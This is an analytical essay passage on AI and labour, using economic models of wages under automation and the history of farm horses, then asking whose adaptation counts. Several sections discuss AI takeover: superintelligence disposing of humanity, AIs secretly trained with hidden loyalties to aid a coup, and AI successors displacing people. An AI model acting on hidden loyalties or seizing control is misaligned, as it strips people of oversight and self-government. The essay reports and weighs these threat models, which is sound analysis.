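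output = A·L^a·K^b

In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If AGI can do any job, deploying it is like adding workers, and each adds less if they all have to share the same buildings and machines. For example, if labor, including AGI, always receives two-thirds of income, eight times as many workers with the same capital would earn half as much each.

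Barnett acknowledges that capital would grow too, because AGIs could build factories and do research. If labour and capital grew at the same rate and nothing else was scarce, wages would not fall. His long-run argument therefore depends on things that nobody can produce more of, such as land. He adds that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, a growing population of AIs would compete with people for land and energy, and food would become expensive. If all workers were human, starvation would eventually reduce their number and push wages back up, but AIs that need less energy than people could keep working for wages too low for any person to live on.

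Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument about physical limits can't support the 20-year estimate, because he thinks technology is still far from those limits. That estimate must depend on AIs multiplying faster than the roads, factories and other capital they work with.

The economist Philip Trammell thinks a shortage of natural resources would matter little at first, because they account for a small share of income today. He also argues that if a robot could do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that kilowatt-hour would be worth much more than it is now, so the common intuition that nobody would then pay a person a decent wage is mistaken.

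### A model with two ways to produce

Wages could also fall without any shortage of land. A comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches how, and Trammell analyses nearly the same case. Suppose that people can work with tools, or machines can produce things on their own:

output = A_h·L^α·K_h^(1−α) + A_r·K_r

K_h is the capital that workers use as tools, and K_r is the capital that produces output without workers. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is labour's share of what people and their tools produce together.

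Owners move capital to wherever it earns more, until an extra unit earns the same in both uses. A unit working alone earns A_r, while an extra unit of tools earns (1−α)·A_h·(L/K_h)^α. Setting these equal gives the amount of tools per worker:

K_h/L = [(1−α)·A_h/A_r]^(1/α)

The wage is what an extra worker adds, α·A_h·(K_h/L)^(1−α). Putting the amount of tools per worker into this expression gives:

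wage = constant × A_h^(1/α) × A_r^(−(1−α)/α)

The constant depends only on α. Better technology for people raises wages, while better full automation lowers them because automation draws capital away from workers.

If α is 2/3, as economists often assume, the exponents are 1.5 and −0.5. Suppose A_h grows by 2 per cent a year and A_r by 10 per cent. Wages then fall by about 2 per cent a year (1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −2) and halve in about 35 years. To keep wages steady, A_h would have to grow a third as fast as A_r, or about 3.3 per cent a year.

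In the next example, A_h stays at 3, there are 20 units of capital for each worker, and A_r rises from 0.25 to 1.

| Per worker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital used as tools | 8 | 1 |
| Capital working alone | 12 | 19 |
| Output of people with tools | 6 | 3 |
| Output of automated capital | 3 | 19 |
| Total output | 9 | 22 |
| Wage | 4 | 2 |

If workers need a wage of 3 to live, they can no longer live on what they earn, even though the economy produces more than twice as much as before. Cheaper goods would not help them, because the model already measures wages by the goods they buy. The workers are as capable as before, but most of their tools are gone. Much the same happened to English farm horses as horse-drawn equipment wore out.

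The example also supports Jones's point about sudden change. While A_r is below about 0.14, all 20 units of capital earn more as tools, so nobody uses full automation and improvements in it don't affect wages. Above that level, every improvement in A_r lowers wages.

The growth rates of 2 and 10 per cent are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that machines can already produce everything without people. If one essential step still needed a person, that step would limit the growth of automated output, and the wage for doing it might rise.

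### When new technology has to raise wages

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) argue that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage. They also argue that it will raise the average wage if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as most data suggest they have.

An earlier version, Caselli and Manning (2017), sets out the assumptions that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive, and that the interest rate is constant. Under the first two, everything the economy produces goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. New technology produces more from the same inputs, so if each unit of capital still earns what it did before, the gain has to go to workers. Some workers may still lose, but all of them gain if they can move freely between occupations.

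The two-method model satisfies the first two assumptions, and it has only one good, so investment goods cannot become more expensive than consumer goods. But it breaks the assumption of a constant interest rate. Once machines can work alone, a unit of capital earns A_r, which rises from 0.25 to 1 in the example. Output per worker rises by 13, but the owners of the 20 units of capital receive 15 more, so wages fall by 2.

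Caselli and Manning accept that a rising interest rate could lower wages. Simon, who had published a simpler version of their result in 1965, made the same exception. In a comment on Digitopoly, the economist Ben Moll said he and two colleagues were working on a model in which the result fails because the supply of capital cannot expand freely.

Economists often treat the interest rate as constant in the long run because a high return encourages saving, and the extra capital brings the return back down. On Robert Allen's account of Engels' pause, industrial Britain roughly followed this pattern, but its capital needed workers. Machines that work alone don't, so in the model no amount of saving brings the return below A_r. A constant interest rate is therefore hardest to defend under full automation, the case people worry about most.

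The proof also compares one settled economy with another, so even where it holds, it doesn't cover people who spend their whole careers in the transition between them, as many British workers did after 1800.

### Three differences between people and horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies to Barnett and others that human workers differ from horses in three ways.

He argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces workers at the same ratio in every task. An AI that did the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists would not be one. Economists find that even graduates and non-graduates are imperfect substitutes for each other. If AI is an imperfect substitute, people could specialise in the work where its lead is smallest, which would free AIs for what they do best.

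The history of farm horses does not support this contrast. Tractors had a much larger advantage over horses at ploughing than at carting fodder, yet horses lost most of their work. Tabarrok also concedes that AI could make the things people produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than each person's output rises.

His second difference is that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. The people who still farm make a living even though food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them produce far more. But canals and harvesting machines also made horses more productive, until engines could do the pulling. In the model, a rise in A_h is enough only if it is at least a third as fast as the rise in A_r.

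People may also find their existing skills less useful as AI spreads. A reader of the horse employment essay imagines someone whose job is mostly talking to colleagues, nearly all of whom have been replaced by AIs. Barnett and Tabarrok disagree more about the distant future than the near one, since Barnett also thinks innovation could keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives.

Finally, Tabarrok argues that people own the machines and will spend the profits on things that other people provide. When technology makes some goods very cheap, people often spend the savings on services that are hard to automate. Google made research much easier, he notes, but people spend the gains on restaurant meals and health care instead of on Google. Some customers will also want handmade goods. Horses owned nothing, and the profits from tractors mostly went to things that horses could not supply.

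Owning capital protects people's incomes better than it protects their wages. In the example above, the income of someone who works and owns the average 20 units of capital rises from 9 to 22, while the income of a worker who owns nothing falls from 4 to 2. A worker needs about 2.7 units, or 13 per cent of the average holding, to break even. In the United States, the poorer half of households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, so their average wealth is one-twentieth of the national average. On these numbers, many of them would lose unless the government redistributed some of the gains.

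In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to become much richer, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in predicting that people will be richer. Trammell also expects most people eventually to live on investments or redistribution. If so, people would fare much better than the horses did, but as owners or recipients of public money rather than as workers.

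Tabarrok says his argument could fail if robots became about as intelligent as people and replaced many of them, but AI didn't advance far enough to make society much richer. It could also fail if people spent most of their time in virtual reality and most of their money on status goods that only AI can make.

### The horses that people kept

Another reply to the comparison is that millions of horses are still alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they answer that people keep horses mainly because they like them. If someone had built an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, fewer real ones would be left. In their view, a superintelligent AI could find a more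 efficient use for the matter and energy that people consume, so people would survive only if it cared about them in particular. They think an AI built in a race between companies probably would not.

They describe the horses' decline as a massive upsurge in death, though horse numbers on American farms fell mostly because breeders produced fewer foals. They are right that a similar fall in human numbers would be the worst event in history. But the horses' decline shows only how human owners, with human feelings and needs, treated their animals. It isn't evidence about what an AI would want. One reader of the horse employment essay joked that, to a horse, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims suit those in its care. Amish farmers could buy tractors but choose to plough with horses.

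Losing control of AI is a separate danger from low wages. Tabarrok assumes that people will own AIs and direct what they do. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody would control a superintelligent AI, owning shares in the company that built it would not protect people.

### How much work AI can replace in 2026

So far, AI has taken over parts of jobs more often than whole ones. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five or ten years software would read scans better than radiologists could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. This is partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Besides reading scans, radiologists also compare them with a patient's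 history, decide which cases are urgent and explain the results. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in *Messy Jobs* (2026) that most jobs, like this one, are bundles of tasks that are difficult to separate.

Lowrey gives software engineers as another example. According to myportal.gr, she says companies employed 6 per cent more of them than a year earlier, partly because they wanted people to build AI products.

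Some of the people who forecast mass unemployment have also softened their predictions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports that by mid-2026 Amodei was saying AI would replace large parts of jobs and change what people do in them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Others had not softened their predictions. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

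Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise American unemployment by only about 0.6 percentage points, or a million people, at its peak, according to Fortune (2026). It expected new occupations to absorb workers, since only 40 per cent of Americans work in occupations that existed 85 years ago. But that figure comes from a period when people still had to control the machines, so it can't show what will happen if they no longer have to.

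On the other side, AI is quickly becoming cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. It also calculates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. The American labour force is about 170 million people. An agent may not be able to do a person's job, but if AI becomes a general substitute for human workers, firms would not have to wait decades for enough of it, as farmers did for tractors. Young people's employment has also fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, although AI may not be the only cause.

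AI in late 2026 can therefore replace people in many computer tasks, but not yet in most whole jobs. It is further from replacing them in physical work, such as caring for people in their homes, which Lowrey notes is the most common job in America.

Employment figures may be slow to show if this changes. Demand for horses also grew while machines took over parts of their work, so a shortage of radiologists could reflect either a lasting partnership with AI or an early stage of replacement. In 1940, the number of farms that still kept horses gave little sign of how much of the pulling had shifted to tractors. The share of work that AI does without a person's help would probably give an earlier warning than the number of people employed.

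## Who counts as humanity in the question about AI

People who predict that humanity will adapt to AI treat the whole species as the group that adapts. Humanity has come through every technology so far, which few smaller groups have done. But some humans were always the adopters, an advantage that weavers, spinners and horses lacked. Mill owners chose the power looms, AT&T's managers ordered the mechanical switches, and farmers bought the tractors. In New Zealand, tribes with muskets drove out tribes without them, and settlers later took land from both.

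New technologies have displaced some humans too, at times hundreds of thousands of them, but never all of humanity at once. We can therefore learn little from past technologies about how humanity as a whole would cope with being displaced, just as a man who got richer each time he closed one of his factories has learned little about how he would cope with being laid off.

The closest thing to an exception is the Neanderthals, humans of another kind who made tools and used fire. They disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans arriving. Archaeologists disagree about how much competition with modern humans contributed, since climate and the small size of Neanderthal groups may also have mattered. People alive today descend mostly from modern humans, so hardly anyone thinks of the Neanderthals' disappearance as humanity failing to adapt.

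### What a survivor can learn from surviving

Only a species that still exists can look back on its record. Imagine two scenarios in which 1,000 species each invent ten dangerous technologies. Each invention has a 1 per cent chance of wiping out its inventors in the first scenario and a 20 per cent chance in the second.

| Risk from each technology | Species left after ten | Record that each survivor sees |
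|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 904 | Ten successes, no failures |
| 20 per cent | 107 | Ten successes, no failures |

Any surviving species will find no extinction in its own past, however high the risk was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will therefore tend to underestimate the likelihood of any disaster that would have left nobody to record it.

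Other philosophers think this is a mistake. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas also rejects the supposed bias. If survival counts as evidence, a species that began with no opinion should think the safer version about eight times as likely as the other, because 904 is about eight times 107.

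Leslie's view seems right, since a species is more likely to be alive if its technologies are safe. But its survival is evidence about the risk of extinction from technologies like those already tried. It can't show that the next technology will resemble them.

Survivorship bias also doesn't explain why our history contains no loss of humanity's standing, since a species that had lost control of its future might still be around to read its history. The absence of such a loss is therefore real evidence that looms and engines did not threaten that standing. It is weak evidence about AI, because people ran those machines.

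When a group smaller than humanity fails to adapt, other people are left to write about it, which is why historians can study the hand-loom weavers.

### What carried over from one technology to the next

The best reply to these doubts is that people coped with earlier technologies because they had institutions and a general ability to adapt, and that they still have both. This reply does not depend on how many technologies humanity has survived. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

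"AI as Normal Technology" objects to treating AI as a rival species. It argues that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power to tools. Our bodies and brains differ little from those of people who lived before modern technology, yet we can alter the planet's climate. The paper therefore argues that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and that it would not be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

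Their historical examples are of societies bringing dangerous industries under control. American steamboat companies and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because customers could not judge the risk and the companies did not bear the full cost of accidents. Regulation then made the companies bear that cost. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new rules for halting trading.

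Narayanan and Kapoor also think there will be time to respond. American factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, while more and more jobs consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

If people stay in charge of AI, humanity will remain the adopter, and its record will be a reasonable guide. This is a better argument than a tally of past successes because it explains them, but it rests on a prediction that the history of steamboats can't confirm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms which require a person to approve every AI decision will tend to lose out to less careful ones. They rely instead on audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, and they expect badly controlled AI to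 make too many errors to be profitable. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

They call AI "normal" but still expect it to bring job losses in some occupations, and they worry about inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power. Even if they are right about humanity as a whole, many people could fare as badly as the hand-loom weavers.

Critics argue that a technology's slow arrival does not show that it is a familiar kind of technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The tractor supports this objection, since it spread slowly and the delay did not help horses.

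A second objection, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Even the regimes responsible for the worst atrocities relied on human workers and soldiers, which set some limit on how long they could ignore basic human needs. A government that ran on AI might have no such limit.

The two sides agree more than one might expect about when the historical record would stop being useful. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that before strong AGI, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks, and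 that if strong AGI comes into use within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in this case their view will have failed or stopped being useful, though it might survive if strong AGI arrived more slowly.

They disagree about how likely that is. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon outgrow the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that many of those limits lie outside the AI, in laws, organisations and slow real-world testing, so a better design would not remove them. They added that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to build their own successors.

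Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI does not yet build itself, though the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better AI, and Anthropic has an interest in how its progress looks. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls AI a tool with which "we as a species" can equip ourselves. He then describes how humanity's role could change, saying that the more the effort succeeds, the more likely the tool is to become independent.

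### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas as an example of a whole species at the mercy of another. He points out that their ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future except the one that humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people can keep their autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

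For a long time people had a reason to breed more horses because they were useful, whereas gorillas did no work for humans that a machine could take over. Gorillas declined because farmers, loggers and miners wanted the same forests. Their case suggests that AI could threaten humans by competing for land and energy, even if it took nobody's job.

The number of gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa rose from about 250 in a 1981 census to about 600 in a census in 2015–16. They recovered because governments and conservationists chose to protect them and tourists were willing to pay to see them. Judged by population, this is a success, but the gorillas' standing is the same as it was in 1981.

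The main weakness of the comparison is that the ancestors of gorillas did not design humans. AI developers can test their systems, change their aims or decide to stop producing them, which gorillas' ancestors could not do with early humans. Russell uses the problem to argue that developers should build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that AI will work for people, whereas humans never worked for gorillas, which is a fair point as long as the AI keeps taking instructions.

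When humanity is the unit, adaptation succeeds if people still decide what happens to them and fails if they die out or live on whatever terms the machines allow. This unit covers the worst outcomes better than any smaller one, but it doesn't distinguish a world governed by eight billion people from a world governed by one person.

### A few people in control

If one person ruled the world through an army of obedient AIs, a human would still be in charge. Anyone who thinks this would be a disaster is judging the outcome by how it affects people or groups within the species, rather than the species as a whole.

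Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the division to fall between people who own or control AI and everyone else. They argue that once AI can do ordinary people's work, a government's main reason left to look after those people will be that they can threaten its hold on power by voting or rebelling.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, they draw a comparison with countries that depend on oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Norway did best, with a national oil fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil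 service when it found oil.

A government that doesn't need its people's labour may still treat them well. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that autocrats with oil decide how much to spend on their people partly by judging how dangerous those people could become. This explanation is worrying for anyone who hopes a future AI state would follow Oman, because an AI police force might make the public much less dangerous.

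Even in their best case, a richer and more unequal Norway, everyone lives comfortably but nobody without capital can affect much outside their own circle. At present, a rich investor has to persuade gifted people to work with him, and some of them become powerful that way. If he could instead buy as many copies of a gifted AI as he could afford, people who started with talent but no money would lose their main way to rise. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy of AI owners would hold almost unchecked power.

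*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI soldiers and officials might obey one leader without question, or somebody might secretly train them to be loyal to that leader while they appeared to serve the state. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself. The paper recommends that developers check AI systems for hidden loyalties and that no single person control the most powerful ones.

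Drago and Laine are less sure that AI makes coups easier. A coup would need fewer people to cooperate, but a government could also write limits on its army's behaviour into software, and those limits might be harder to ignore than an officer's oath.

If "humanity" means the majority who don't own AI, success means that they keep a share of the wealth and enough power to remove their rulers. If a small group keeps the wealth and power for itself, humanity has failed to adapt, even if that group feeds everyone else well and cures every disease.

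This way of dividing humanity assumes that somebody stays in control of the AI. If power passed to the AI systems, the owners would lose it along with everyone else. Drago and Laine allow for this in their worst case, in which people keep favouring AI's power over human prosperity until humanity goes extinct. The division could also change before then, since an AI company's engineers might be among the winners only until the company no longer needed them.

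The remedy is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to prevent power from becoming concentrated. Drago and Laine reply on the Intelligence Curse website that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, because the incentives might turn against ordinary people while reformers are still at work. They therefore also want technology that keeps people economically useful. If such technology is possible, it would protect people better than rules that a government could later repeal, but firms would need a reason to prefer it to cheaper automation.

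### Competing nations

Governments tend to think about AI in terms of their own nations, with good reason. A nation has courts, taxes and an army, so it can act on a decision in a way that a class or a species can't. Nations that fall behind can also lose their independence, as the tribes of Waikato did.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or leading the most prestigious industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States spread new ways of making machinery through more of its industries and grew more powerful. In the 1980s Japan did very well in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American firms used computers more widely.

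Ding attributes much of the difference to education. The successful countries trained many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. This gave governments a selfish reason to invest in their citizens, and helps explain why national power and popular welfare often rose together after 1850. Drago and Laine think AI that replaces workers would break this link, because a state could become stronger without educating its people.

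Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, gives a more general reason to doubt that competition serves citizens. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that military and economic rivalry pushes societies towards whatever technologies and institutions make them stronger. A state that refuses them may be conquered or fall behind, so the arrangements that last are those that help states compete, whether or not people like living under them.

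Farming may have spread in this way. Judging from their skeletons, early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But an acre of crops fed more people than an acre of forest, so farmers could outnumber neighbouring foragers and take their land. Farming societies succeeded even if the average farmer would have been healthier as a forager.

A modern government might face a similar choice over taxes. Suppose two rival countries each earn 100 a year from AI. The first spends 30 on its jobless citizens and reinvests the rest in AI, while the second reinvests everything. If the return is 10 per cent a year, the first country's AI income grows by 7 per cent a year and the second's by 10 per cent. After twenty years, the first earns about 387 a year and the second about 673. If jobless citizens contribute nothing to national strength, competition favours the second country.

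The example leaves out, among other things, that people with nothing to lose may riot and that a country can deter an attack without being the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments will race to use AI carelessly, since most of the accidents would happen at home. They point out that countries did not race to develop nuclear power as they did nuclear weapons. But they leave out military AI, so this doesn't answer Dafoe, whose argument depends heavily on war.

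A nation succeeds if it keeps its independence and its power relative to other nations, and fails if it has to obey a stronger rival. Not every country can succeed, since one country's relative gain is another's loss. A government can also succeed by this standard while its citizens have no influence over it.

### One person at a time

Of these units, only the individual can suffer or enjoy anything. When we say that a nation or a class is miserable, we mean that the people in it are. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used this fact to object to adding up different people's gains and losses. He complained that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, treat society as if it were one person. A person can reasonably accept pain today for pleasure tomorrow, but the trade is much harder to justify if somebody else gets the pleasure.

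Rawls proposed that people choose the basic rules of society as if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow income inequalities only if these made the worst-off group as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle.

The invented town with the power looms shows what this principle does and doesn't protect. The table assumes that taxes don't change how much anyone produces. (Rawls meant his principle for a whole society and for people's prospects over a lifetime, so weekly wages in one town are a simplification.)

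| Arrangement | Weavers receive | Everyone else receives | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power looms | 20s | 10s | 10s |
| Looms, no levy | 5s | 13s | 5s |
| Looms, weavers repaid in full | 20s | 11s 4d | 11s 4d |
| Looms, equal incomes | 12s 2d | 12s 2d | 12s 2d |

The second row passes the compensation test because the winners could have repaid the weavers. Under the difference principle, that row ranks last and equal incomes rank first, even though equal incomes leave the weavers almost 8 shillings a week poorer than they were before the looms. So Rawls's principle protects people from being left at the bottom, but it doesn't guarantee repayment of everything they lose. Someone who thinks every loss should be repaid will prefer the third row.

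His first principle is more relevant to standing. Rawls gave basic liberties, including the right to vote and hold office, priority over income, at least in societies rich enough to sustain them. On this view, a large payment from AI profits would not make up for losing an effective say in government.

Rawls had less to offer people born at a bad time. He quoted the Russian writer Alexander Herzen's complaint that later generations benefit from the work of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices, and answered that nobody can change the order in which generations live. But he thought justice limits how much one generation should have to save for the next. The British workers of 1820 might reasonably have said they had passed that limit.

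If each person is a unit, adaptation succeeds only when nobody has to bear a serious loss for other people's benefit without compensation. It fails if even one weaver is ruined and not compensated. By this standard, people have failed to adapt to almost every important technology, including many that most of us are glad to have. If each person could have vetoed the power loom, Britain would not have adopted it, and cloth would have stayed expensive for the poor.

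The individual is also an awkward unit for measuring power. In a country with 100 million voters, each voter has so little influence that losing it would hardly change their life. If all of them lost it, each could truthfully say they had lost almost no influence, though together they would have lost control of the government.

### Descendants made of software

Anyone who accepts that Britain adapted because the weavers' grandchildren did well is already counting successors. Robin Hanson takes this further, arguing that every generation loses control of the world to a later one with different values, and that people generally accept this. A medieval farmer would probably dislike much about the present, but few people think he should have been able to prevent it. If AI systems are also our descendants, since people make them and train them on human culture, their taking over would be another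 case of this very old pattern.

In an exchange with readers on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the main difference AI makes is that some things that were going to happen anyway might happen sooner. He gives the example of wages. Over the past thousand years, people have learned to increase wealth much faster than before, but not population, so wealth per person has risen. He expects wages to return to subsistence once somebody finds a way to increase the population faster. When a reader suggested that people would revolt first, Hanson answered that storming the Bastille would lower wages further. Another reader parodied his position as telling someone about to be eaten by a robot that a predator is just a faster parasite.

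If AI systems took over, the timing would matter a great deal to the people alive then. People usually make way for their children by growing old, and the children often look after them. A takeover in ten years would displace people in the middle of their lives, along with children who had expected a turn of their own.

It is also unclear what makes something a descendant. Readers on Overcoming Bias pressed Hanson on whether a lineage means people's genes or their culture, because one can be passed on without the other. A culture whose members have few children can still grow by attracting other people's children. An AI trained on human writing inherits some of our culture and none of our genes. If inheriting culture is enough, a language model may qualify as a descendant, but so might a library that could copy itself.

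Many people would want to know whether the successors have any experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels with no conscious beings to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If the AIs did have feelings and lived well, Hanson's case would be much stronger, and preferring biological descendants might be mere prejudice.

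If humanity is treated as a lineage, it succeeds if our descendants of either kind last and flourish, and fails if the line dies out or stops developing. The problem is that very little then counts as failure. People outside Africa typically get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so there is more Neanderthal DNA in the world today than when Neanderthals were alive. The Neanderthal lineage would therefore count as rather successful, even though there have been no Neanderthals for about 40,000 years.
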